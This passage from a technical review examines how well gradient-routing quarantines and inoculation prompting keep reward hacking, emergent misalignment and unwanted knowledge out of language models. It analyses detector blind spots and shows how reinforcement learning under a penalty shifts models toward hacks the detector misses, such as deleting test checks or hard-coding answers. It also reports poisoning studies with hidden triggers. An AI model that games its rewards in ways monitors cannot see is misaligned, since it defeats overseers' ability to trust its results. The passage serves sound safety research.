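One comparison by Ward and colleagues helps separate absorption from inoculation. In their supervised coding experiment, they tried an inoculation adapter, which trains the quarantine on the labelled hacking attempts alone and then freezes it. The deployed weights then train on the remaining data with the frozen quarantine switched on. This should reduce the model's errors on missed hacks, but the quarantine cannot absorb any of the new updates. GRAFT, in which the quarantine continues to learn, did better.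 That suggests smaller errors do not fully explain GRAFT's results, although they trained only one model with each method.

### Natural labelling errors on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM on naturally noisy labels. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. An existing Wikipedia classifier scored each article on a range of topics, and they labelled the article with only the highest-scoring one. An article labelled as medicine could therefore contain a lot of biology and count as clean.

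They compared SGTM with two filters. The narrow filter discarded biology articles, and the broad one also discarded articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match each method on each subject, as a percentage of the ordinary model's full run. The best result is a low figure for biology and high figures for the other subjects.

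| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, quarantine deleted | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed more biology than the broad filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. Filtering improved performance on general topics because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and spent more of those steps on general topics. The outcome was similar in a second test, where the unwanted subject was military history and warfare.

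We can't calculate a leakage figure because nobody knows how much biology the other articles contained. But λm was probably well above 0.02, given the experiment's design. Shilov and colleagues chose a random 10% of the non-biology articles for the confidently clean group, and any biology in those articles trained the deployed weights with the quarantine off. If that biology leaked at full strength, the average λm was at least about 0.1. SGTM could still beat the narrow filter, which let all the stray biology leak.

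The table also shows a drawback of absorption. Deleting the quarantine left the model with much less knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the narrow filter did, although both methods trained on all the articles about those subjects. SGTM was also slightly worse on general topics, but that difference is far too small to explain the loss. The quarantine had probably absorbed useful material that resembled biology. Ward and colleagues describe the same risk for reward hacking, where honest attempts also update the quarantine, so deleting it may remove some of what the model learned from them.

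To find out whether the biology knowledge was gone or only hidden, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The SGTM and broad-filter models each needed 350 steps, and the narrow-filter model needed 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50, so the removal seems mostly genuine. But SGTM recovered faster at first than a narrow-filter model that was equally good at general topics, so some of its biology knowledge may have been hidden rather than removed.

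### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested absorption at a larger scale and with much rarer material. Their design, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), has a separate module for each restricted subject. A layer's output is the sum of a large shared part, which is always active, and any modules that are switched on. Training on general text updates the shared part, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the shared part works well with or without a module.

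The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each accounted for about 0.25% of the data. For one test, Roland and colleagues hid half of all labels while training a 400-million-parameter model. When a batch had no label, they switched on every module and let the batch update all the weights, so the method did not control which parts learned from it.

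They report results as a compute ratio. They first record how an ordinary model's loss on a subject falls during training, and then find the point at which it matched the loss of the model they are testing:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss / training in its full run

A ratio of 0.60 on a restricted subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

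With half the labels missing, GRAM's average ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 after Roland and colleagues deleted the modules. The ratio was 0.85 both for filtering and for a method that trains the shared network first, then adds modules for the labelled subjects. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and filtering's was 0.99. These are averages over three runs, with a margin of about 0.01 on the restricted subjects.

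The add-on method's failure fits Cloud and colleagues' conjecture, because its modules did not yet exist when the unlabelled text trained the shared network and so could not absorb anything. GRAM's advantage is more surprising, because its gate lets labelled restricted text update the shared weights half the time. About three-quarters of all restricted text, labelled and unlabelled, updated GRAM's shared weights, compared with half under filtering, yet GRAM's shared weights learned less from it than the filtered model's did.

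A model learns a good deal from general text about how to predict a virology paper, so the ratio stays well above zero even if the model never trains on virology. A ratio of 0.60 therefore does not mean a leak rate of 0.60. For example, when half the labels were missing, filtering removed half of the restricted text but lowered the ratio only from 1 to 0.85.

Converting 0.60 into a leak rate would require the ratio for a model of the same size trained on no restricted text. The closest comparison is a single run at 200 million parameters with full labels. In that run, the add-on method had a ratio of 0.61 after deletion left only a shared network that had never trained on the restricted subjects. If a model of GRAM's size with no restricted training would also have a ratio of about 0.61, GRAM's missed batches taught the shared weights very little. But that ratio probably falls as models grow,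 so the comparison across sizes may understate GRAM's leak.

A separate experiment with children's stories suggests that absorption can be incomplete even with perfect labels. When Roland and colleagues let every restricted story update the shared weights with its module switched on, the ratio after deletion was 0.89, compared with 0.69 when they blocked all those updates. The modules absorbed part of what the stories taught, but allowing the updates removed most of the difference between blocking them and ordinary training.

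Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's result with missing labels to absorption, but say they have not investigated this directly. For this test, they also had to reduce each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of the ordinary network's corresponding layers, and it is unknown whether the advantage depends on that change. Half of the virology labels were missing, but the labelled half still covered the same kinds of virology. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question in their summary of the work.

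### Why two LoRA adapters separate less well

The form of the quarantine may also affect λm. Developers often adapt an existing model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA for both the deployed weights and the quarantine, and found that it separated behaviour less well than the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adapters they eventually used, which are small networks with a hidden layer.

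Their explanation starts with what happens when two corrections apply to the same matrix. The model uses only the sum

W + Δ₁ + Δ₂

where Δ₁ is the deployed correction and Δ₂ is the quarantine's. If each correction can be any matrix at all, a small change to Δ₁ has exactly the same effect as that change to Δ₂, so the two always have the same gradient. Every missed episode then updates both equally, however much the quarantine has already learned about cheating. This is the simpler version of the earlier calculation, in which the quarantine reduces the error but never takes more than half of a missed episode's update.

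An MLP adapter has its own hidden units. If caught episodes have trained some of the quarantine's units to respond to cheating, those units are active on a missed hack and their outgoing weights receive large gradients. The deployed adapter has different units, which may hardly respond to the hack. The quarantine can then receive most of the update, as in the layered version of the calculation.

Real LoRA corrections are products of small matrices, so their gradients are not identical. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of the problem to build up during training and make the two adapters more alike. They think this probably explains the difference they saw, but they did not test it separately.

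Roland and colleagues, however, found that GRAM performed about equally well with LoRA and MLP modules in 100-million-parameter models. But every example in that comparison had a label, so the modules had no missed episodes to absorb. The two findings are compatible if the form of the adapter matters mainly when labels are missing.

### Knowledge and conduct

The leakage of 0.5% to 2% was measured by how well models of 64 million parameters predict Spanish text. The Wikipedia and GRAM results also come from text prediction, in models that are small by current standards. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, notes that the evaluations did not cover real tasks and that nobody has tested the method at the scale of leading models. Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model can know how to rewrite a test without doing it, so a quarantine that keeps out 99% of some knowledge may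 have a very different effect on what the model does.

The closest evidence on conduct comes from Ward and colleagues' coding experiment, in which the deployed model never hacked when the prompt told it to. As a control, they trained the same pair of adapters on all the data without using the labels, then deleted one adapter. With the same prompt, that model hacked on about 80% of the tasks. Deleting half of the added weights was therefore not enough on its own, and the labels made a large difference.

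This result cannot be converted into a leak rate the way Shilov and colleagues converted their Spanish losses. That would require training a series of ordinary models on increasing numbers of hacking attempts and finding the one that hacks as often as the deployed model. But Ward and colleagues' model trained on no hacking attempts still hacked about 30% of the time when told to, so a hacking rate of zero is lower than even the first model in such a series would show.

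## How does leaked training turn into misbehaviour?

Residual exposure measures how much bad training reaches the deployed weights, but users care about how often the model misbehaves. The relationship between the two is called the dose-response curve. Depending on its shape, the same exposure could produce a model that cheats on one task in ten or one in a million.

### Three possible curves

The curves are easier to compare if exposure is expressed as a fraction of what ordinary training would give, x = R / b. This fraction equals sλc + (1 − s)λm, the bracketed term in the formula for R. If a detector misses 5% of bad episodes, x is 0.05 for filtering and 0.001 for a sealed quarantine with λm = 0.02.

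Suppose that ordinary training (x = 1) would produce a model that misbehaves at 80% of its opportunities, and that a model with no exposure never misbehaves. Many curves fit those two facts. Here are three illustrative ones, where M is the rate of misbehaviour:

proportional: M = 0.8x

early-saturating: M = 0.84x / (x + 0.05)

threshold: M = 0.85x⁴ / (x⁴ + 0.5⁴)

The early-saturating curve climbs steeply and then flattens, as it would if a few examples were enough to teach the misbehaviour. The threshold curve stays near zero until bad examples are common.

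| Curve | No gate | Filtering, 10% missed | Filtering, 5% missed | Sealed quarantine, 5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80% | 8% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Early-saturating | 80% | 56% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Threshold | 80% | 0.14% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |

If the curve is proportional, a filter that misses 5% of bad episodes leaves 5% of the misbehaviour. With the early-saturating curve, the same filter leaves more than half, and lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% only reduces the misbehaviour rate from 56% to 42%. The quarantine helps most in this case, because absorption can push exposure down to the steep part of the curve. With the threshold curve, filtering alone is good enough and a quarantine adds almost nothing. The danger is that a developer may see no misbehaviour until exposure is close to the threshold.

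Earlier training changes where a model starts on the curve from leaked training to misbehaviour. If the curve saturates early, a model with a lot of previous exposure is already on the flat part, so new leaks add little misbehaviour. If the curve has a threshold, previous exposure could leave the model just below the steep part, where even a small leak increases misbehaviour a lot.

It is also unclear whether to measure dose by the share of bad examples (R) or their total number (NR). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the data. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of bad ones, so neither measure alone determines the outcome.

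*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some bad examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most harmful ones differ between models. Two detectors with the same sensitivity could therefore leave the model with very different amounts of misbehaviour, depending on which examples they miss.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the most detailed measurements of how missed examples change behaviour, although its method has no removable weights. In training, each prompt includes an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. If the data contain code that cheats on tests, for instance, the instruction is to hard-code the answers the tests expect. The developer leaves the instruction out at deployment.

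If the instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts little pressure on it to cheat under ordinary prompts, as with the inoculation effect in a quarantine. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this, as instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better, although the correlation was noisy. The method requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, and it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

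The developer deletes nothing at the end, so the behaviour stays in the weights. The developer relies on it staying tied to the instruction, but it can leak, meaning the model shows it under prompts that don't ask for it.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* tries to reduce this leakage by using the inoculation prompt on all examples except a small set that the developer trusts to be clean. The trusted examples get a variety of other prompts, including neutral prompts, irrelevant statements, and instructions to avoid the unwanted behaviour or do the opposite. Choosing the trusted set requires a detector, and a bad example that ends up in that set teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts.

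### What labelling errors did

The researchers tested six combinations of a model and two traits, one wanted and one unwanted. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One learned to answer in French (wanted) and in capital letters (unwanted), and another learned to use technical terms (wanted) and give reckless financial advice (unwanted). The other unwanted traits were sycophancy, poetic style, dangerous medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For every request in the training data, the researchers had one response with both traits and a matching response with only the wanted one, so they could create a labelling error by swapping one response for the other.

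Each training run used about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. The trusted set supplied 1,250 of these, from 250 different examples each used five times. The other 3,750 were responses with both traits, trained under the inoculation prompt.

To simulate missed examples, the researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the trusted responses with their bad counterparts. These percentages are shares of the trusted set, not of all bad examples, so they are not miss rates in the sense of 1 − s. At the lowest rate, 12 bad examples entered the trusted set and filled 60 positions, about 1.6% of all positions with a bad response. At the two higher rates, this share was about 7.6% and 14%. The simulated detector's sensitivity, measured by position, was therefore about 98%, 92% and 86%.

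The experiment simulated false alarms by putting clean responses under the inoculation prompt. The percentages here are shares of the 3,750 inoculated positions, so the same percentage affects three times as many positions.

The leakage score measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100. A language model assigned the score, except for capital letters, which a program counted. The results are averages over six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the trait, all six combinations, and three training runs for each combination. The average is still not a rate of misbehaviour, because an average of 50 could mean that half the responses show the trait fully and the rest not at all, or that all of them show it moderately.

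With no labelling errors, leakage was 22.4. The table gives the changes from that level, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Error rate | Missed positions | Change in leakage | False-alarm positions | Change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | +7.3 (6.0 to 8.5) | 188 | −0.7 (−2.0 to 0.6) |
| 25% | 310 | +21.4 (18.4 to 24.5) | 938 | −1.5 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| 50% | 625 | +36.5 (33.0 to 39.9) | 1,875 | −2.3 (−4.6 to −0.3) |

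The first misses raised leakage the most per miss. Leakage rose by about 12 points per hundred misses over the first 60 missed positions, 5.6 over the next 250, and 4.8 over the last 315. A straight line from zero to the result at 50% would predict an increase of 3.5 points at the lowest error rate, about half the actual increase.

The steep start looks like the beginning of a curve that saturates early, but after it the curve was nearly straight and had not flattened by the highest error rate. Three error rates are too few to determine the curve's shape below 60 positions, where a good detector would operate.

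In the same experiments, models trained entirely on clean responses scored an average of 15.8 over the six combinations, so most of the 22.4 would be there without any bad training. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which adds the instruction to every example and so uses no trusted set, scored 52.9. Leakage reached 58.9 when half of the trusted set was contaminated, so a badly contaminated trusted set was worse than none.

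Each simulated false alarm also replaced a bad response with a clean one, so the model trained on less bad material. The small decreases in leakage from false alarms therefore do not show that false alarms are useful. Combining both kinds of error at the same rates raised leakage by 4.7, 15.4 and 29.7 points, less than misses alone did.

A missed example probably does more harm here than it would with a quarantine. It trains the model under the kind of prompt users will write, with no removable weights to absorb the update, and it appears five times. The closest equivalent in GRAFT is a bad episode that enters training with the quarantine off. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how behaviour responds to exposure than of the size of λm.

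### Why the shape depends on the test

Other researchers have varied the share of bad training data without any gate. Much of this work is about emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

In some experiments, misbehaviour seems to appear only once the share of bad training data passes a threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect data, and misalignment appeared only when the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But an internal feature linked to misalignment was already active at 5%, when the behavioural tests still gave a score of zero, so the training had changed the model before those tests could detect it.

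In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something similar by changing the test. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

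They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the code-like prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment levelled off early, and increasing the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% added less than three percentage points. Models trained on only 5% insecure code also showed some misalignment under this prompt. These results are averages, and the pattern varied a lot between questions. Misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code on some questions and appeared abruptly on others.

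In another of their experiments, recipes contained poison only if they included fish. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting can leave similar triggers. Prompts worded like the inoculation prompt sometimes brought the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.

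Whether a model reasons before answering can affect its behaviour as much as the prompt does. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied the harmful share from none to all. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded 75%, and the change became visible at 90%. With reasoning off, the behaviour of the same trained model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, as did that of Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering.

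The same weights can give a threshold under one test and something close to a proportional or early-saturating curve under another. If a detector misses 5% of bad episodes and the finished model passes a standard evaluation, the developer can't conclude that the exposure was harmless. Tests that resemble the missed episodes, run with reasoning both on and off, would be more informative. These studies mostly used much larger shares of bad data than a good detector would let through, so they offer little guidance on how steep the curve is near zero exposure.

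### A coding model told to cheat

The supervised experiment by Ward and colleagues is the closest test of behaviour after a quarantine, and its results also depend heavily on the prompt. They trained Qwen3-32B on coding attempts from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of tasks whose grading has exploitable weaknesses. The simulated detector flagged only a fifth of the hacking attempts, so about 44% of the unflagged data still contained hacking.

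The model then attempted 99 tasks that it had not trained on, with up to 64 turns for each. A grading program checked whether each solution passed, and a language model judged whether the attempt involved cheating. In one version of the test, a long instruction told the model that it was an authorised tester and must find a way to pass without doing the intended work.

The cheating rates given earlier (zero for GRAFT, about 30% for perfect filtering and about 80% for the control that ignored the labels) come from the test with that instruction. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly. It also solved about as many tasks correctly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

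Without the instruction, the differences mostly disappeared. The models from GRAFT, perfect filtering and the control all cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the control model solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model did. Models cheated more often only after ordinary training or after filtering with the same 20% detector, which left four-fifths of the hacking attempts in the data.

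The control's cheating rate was below about 5% or around 80%, depending on the prompt. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have seen the low rate and had little reason to prefer GRAFT.

Training with GRAFT led to less cheating than perfect filtering did, which a dose-response curve that only rises with exposure cannot explain. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the quarantine pushed the model towards cheating during training and the deployed weights learned to push the other way on honest attempts. Deleting the quarantine would then leave a model more inclined towards honesty than one that never trained on hacks.

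It is debatable whether that is an improvement. The instruction was an explicit request for an exploit, so the 30% for perfect filtering partly reflects obedience. Ward and colleagues note that refusing to hack in this situation may not be desirable, and they present the result as evidence that GRAFT can change a model's tendencies.

Each method was trained only once, and even setting that aside, zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labels were also random, so the flagged hacks were typical of the missed ones, which probably made it easier for the quarantine to deal with both.

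### How reinforcement learning amplifies a small dose

A model can also pass every test after supervised training and still have absorbed enough leaked training to matter later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced the number puzzle in which a model can rewrite its own test. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

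Several models trained on this contaminated data then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. They almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, some had begun to exploit the test, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96% of problems. The same model did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning without the contaminated data. However, Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated even after training on the same examples, and two smaller models cheated on less than 20% of problems.

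The illustrative filter with 80% sensitivity leaves a similar level of contamination, since 1.1% of the unflagged episodes are bad. If a developer trained a model on that data before reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, the remaining hacks might be enough to start the cheating. A sealed quarantine with λm = 0.02 would reduce exposure to the equivalent of about 0.02% bad data, far below any level Khalifa and colleagues tested.

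They also varied the dose in three smaller models, using 2,000 training examples of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time at every dose, though it reached that rate sooner at higher doses. The other two models cheated about 19% and 40% of the time at the 5% dose, and between 45% and 52% of the time at the higher doses. In all three models, raising the dose from 10% to 20% made little difference to the final rate.

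Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the share of hacks, and contrast this with the finding that the effect depends on the number of bad examples. But their experiment can't separate the two, because it fixed the total at 2,000 examples. The number of hacks therefore rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400 across the three doses.

The amount of leaked training is hard to define in reinforcement learning, because a model that starts to cheat generates more cheating episodes to learn from. A gate that operates throughout reinforcement learning can act on those new episodes as well. Ward and colleagues tested this in six toy environments by making the detector randomly miss some of the hacks it could recognise, lowering its sensitivity to them from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every level, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with a reward penalty,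 and in several environments GRAFT still reduced cheating substantially at 10%. However, GRAFT often worsened performance on the intended task.

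## What happens when the detector has blind spots and training can find them?

Most of the simulated detectors described so far missed bad episodes at random, but real detectors tend to miss the same kinds of episode repeatedly. A detector that looks for deleted tests, for example, may miss every attempt to weaken a test. Such a blind spot can do far more damage than the same number of random misses. The quarantine never receives a labelled example of the missed behaviour, so it may not absorb that behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the behaviour can also become more common, especially if the developer punishes everything the detector catches.

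### Equal sensitivity, unequal exposure

The formula for residual exposure can handle blind spots if each kind of misbehaviour has its own base rate, sensitivity and leak rates. With the subscript k for the kind, the total is

R = Σ bₖ [sₖ λc,ₖ + (1 − sₖ) λm,ₖ]

Like the simpler version, this follows from the definitions and is not a published result. The detector's overall sensitivity is the average of the sₖ, weighted by how common each kind of misbehaviour is. Two detectors with the same overall sensitivity can leave very different amounts of misbehaviour in the deployed model.

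In the illustrative run, 5,000 of 100,000 episodes are bad. Suppose the quarantine has a perfect seal and the detector catches 90% of the bad episodes, which leaves 500 misses. If the misses are random and leak at a rate of 0.02, they affect the deployed weights as much as 10 ordinary bad episodes would. Now suppose instead that the detector misses every bad episode of one kind, 500 in all, and catches the other 4,500.

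| Pattern of misses | Missed episodes | λm for those episodes | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Blind spot, partly absorbed | 500 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Blind spot, not absorbed | 500 | 1 | 500 |

In the last row, the quarantine does no better than filtering, which would also leave 500. Which row applies depends on how similar the overlooked kind of misbehaviour is to the kinds that trained the quarantine. Experiments that hide labels at random can't show which row applies, because they measure λm only for missed episodes that resemble the caught ones.

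The formula also shows where better detection would help most. With a perfect seal, each extra percentage point of sensitivity to a kind of misbehaviour reduces R by 0.01 × bₖλm,ₖ. If the detector were missing some of the 4,500 common episodes, an extra point there would remove 45 misses but reduce the residual by only 0.9. An extra point on the overlooked kind would remove 5 misses and reduce the residual by 5. The benefit may be larger, because training on even a few labelled examples could lead the quarantine to absorb the rest. If catching 50 of the 500 overlooked episodes lowered λm for the others to an illustrative 0.1, the residual would fall from 500 to 45.

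### How reinforcement learning changes the base rate

In supervised training, a blind spot stays the same size because the data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, it can grow. An illustrative calculation uses a rule known as exponential weights, in which training multiplies the share of each type of behaviour by an amount that depends on its reward:

new share ∝ old share × exp(η × reward)

η is the total amount of training. The rule gives the exact optimum when training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training only approximates this optimum.

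Suppose 95.5% of attempts are honest and earn 0.6, because honest work doesn't always get full marks. Another 4% are hacks the detector can see, and 0.5% are hacks it can't. Both kinds of hack earn 1. With η = 10, training has the following effect.

| Type of attempt | Share at the start | After training, no intervention | After training, visible hacks penalised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95.5% | 28% | 78% |
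| Visible hack | 4% | 64% | almost 0 |
| Invisible hack | 0.5% | 8% | 22% |

The penalty reduces total hacking from 72% to 22%, but it nearly triples the rate of invisible hacks, because they no longer compete with visible ones. Visible hacks make up 89% of all hacks at the start, and still do after training without an intervention, since both kinds grow at the same rate. After training with the penalty, almost all the remaining hacks are invisible, so the detector's sensitivity falls sharply even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

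More training widens the gap. At η = 20, the invisible hack reaches 11% without an intervention and 94% with the penalty. Without an intervention, its share can't go much higher, because visible hacks remain eight times as common and the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. Under the penalty, only honest work limits the invisible hack's share, and honest work earns less reward.

### How GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged

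GRAFT, Ward and colleagues' method, uses the detector only to decide which weights to update from each attempt. The attempts made with the quarantine off come from an "anchor" environment, ideally one with nothing to exploit.

In reinforcement learning, each update depends on the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than other attempts at the same task. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. For attempts with the quarantine on, the advantage is normally

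advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) / spread of all rewards

where both the average and the spread cover attempts at the same task.

The detector never alters the reward of these attempts. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, the model answers questions about objects, and a flawed reward gives it a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The detector flags "actually" but not "indeed". "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the plain answer. With the penalty of 10 that the researchers used for this task, the first answer would earn −8.9, and the reward would strongly favour switching to "indeed". With GRAFT, both answers still earn 1.1, so the reward does not favour switching.

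GRAFT doubles the update to the quarantine on flagged attempts. Adam, the optimiser, would otherwise cancel the effect of this doubling, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. GRAFT therefore bases the estimate on what the gradients would have been without routing. The doubling also relies on the two sets of weights being the same size.

In the illustrative calculation, the model with its quarantine attached would follow the "no intervention" column. Missed hacks would make up 8% of its attempts instead of 22%, even before any absorption. But only 28% of its attempts would be honest, so the deployed weights would have fewer good examples to learn from.

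### A blind spot in the number puzzle

For the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues used a detector that flagged every always-pass test and nothing else. The model could also hack the task by deleting the check that each integer appears only once, or by solving an easier problem instead, and the detector would miss both. Before reinforcement learning, 4.7% of attempts were hacks and 2.0% used always-pass tests, so the detector could catch fewer than half of the hacks.

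When trained with a reward penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped writing tests that always pass, but it deleted the integer check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% at the start. A developer relying on the same detector would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

When the researchers instead trained both sets of weights on every attempt and then deleted the quarantine, the remaining model hacked on about 22% of attempts. With GRAFT, the rate was 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. The GRAFT model solved about 79% of puzzles in a version where hacking was impossible, up from 60% before reinforcement learning.

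This is a strong result, but it is only limited evidence about how much missed hacks affect the deployed weights. The kinds of hack that the detector missed never became common, even with the quarantine attached, so the quarantine had little to absorb. GRAFT's advantage also depended on the environment. When Ward and colleagues made hacking impossible on half of the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both hacking and honest performance.

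The quarantine did learn something broader than always-pass tests. On a set of programming problems outside the puzzle training, the model with its quarantine attached hacked on about 40% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It did so mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which the number puzzle doesn't allow. Deleting the quarantine reduced the rate to about 10%. Features learned from one kind of hack can therefore support another, which is what absorbing a blind spot requires. However, Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the one used in training, and in four of them attaching the quarantine hardly changed the hacking rate.

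### Six smaller environments

The same researchers trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. Each environment rewards both an intended task and a hack, and each detector has a blind spot. The last column gives the share of attempts that were hacks before training, followed by the share that were hacks of the kind the detector misses.

| Task | Rewarded hack | What the detector misses | Hacks at the start (all / missed kind) |
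|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more than once | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | Using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Hacks without "indeed" | 14.7% / 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text in between | 4.7% / 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects | The same four words | Hacks that use only "indeed" | 8.0% / 6.4% |
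| Answer questions about cities | The same four words | Hacks without "indeed" | 3.7% / 1.5% |
| Answer questions in a persona | Using flattering words | Hacks without "beautiful" | 3.0% / 2.0% |

Reward penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the detectable hacks, but the models kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the detector missed. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested, and its models still did better than the starting model at the intended tasks. With the quarantine attached, they hacked often but did not learn to avoid detectable hacks.

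These environments suit GRAFT in one respect, because visible hacks dominate and give the quarantine plenty to learn from. Ward and colleagues tuned them so that ordinary training would lead to a high rate of visible hacks and a penalty would fail to suppress invisible ones, but they did not choose the blind spots according to how well GRAFT performed. In the object questions, for instance, each different bonus word earns 0.1, up to 0.3. A hack that escapes the detector can use only "indeed", so it earns 0.1, while a visible hack can earn 0.3.

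A penalty also contributed to GRAFT's results. The quarantine-off attempts, about a fifth of the total, came from the same hackable environments, and flagged ones lost 2 points of reward. The researchers therefore ran another version in which these attempts used only prompts where hacking was impossible. The deployed models in that version did not hack at all, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every quarantine-off one. A reward penalty did not eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of the attempts came from unhackable prompts. However, the unhackable prompts may explain much of the improvement at the intended tasks in this version of GRAFT.

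The tests that lowered the detector's sensitivity to visible hacks from 100% to 10% added random misses to the blind spots. In the object questions, only a fifth of the starting model's hacks were visible, so at 10% sensitivity the detector would have flagged about 2% of the model's hacks. The 2-point penalty was also a weak deterrent at that sensitivity, because it averaged only 0.2 points per visible hack, less than the 0.3 points a model could gain from three bonus words.

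Swapping which hacks the detector could see did more harm than lowering its sensitivity. When Ward and colleagues made this swap in the addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Judging by the starting rates, the swap cut the share of hacks the detector could see from 81% to 19%. But the detector for the object questions started with about the same low share, and GRAFT worked there. The outcome may depend on which hacks come to dominate during training. In the illustrative calculation, swapping the starting shares of the two hacks gives the invisible one 64% of attempts without a penalty and 70% with a penalty. The numbers in the calculation are arbitrary, so the similarity to the measured 60% is a coincidence. GRAFT remained mostly effective after similar swaps in the city and persona tasks, which the researchers attribute to the substantial share of hacks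 that remained visible.

GRAFT can also fail because the model stops producing honest attempts. In the usual sorting task, only prompts without a required output format allow hacking, so the model can easily tell hackable prompts from unhackable ones. Ward and colleagues made a harder version in which the only clue was that unhackable lists began with their largest number. The model copied every list, even when copying earned no reward, so it produced no correctly sorted lists to learn from. GRAFT couldn't correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A reward penalty did slightly better at teaching the model to sort because it reduced the reward for copying.

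### Why undetected hacks might stay out of the deployed weights

Absorption and inoculation reduce what each missed hack teaches the deployed weights. Ward and colleagues propose a third explanation for GRAFT's results, pre-empted exploration.

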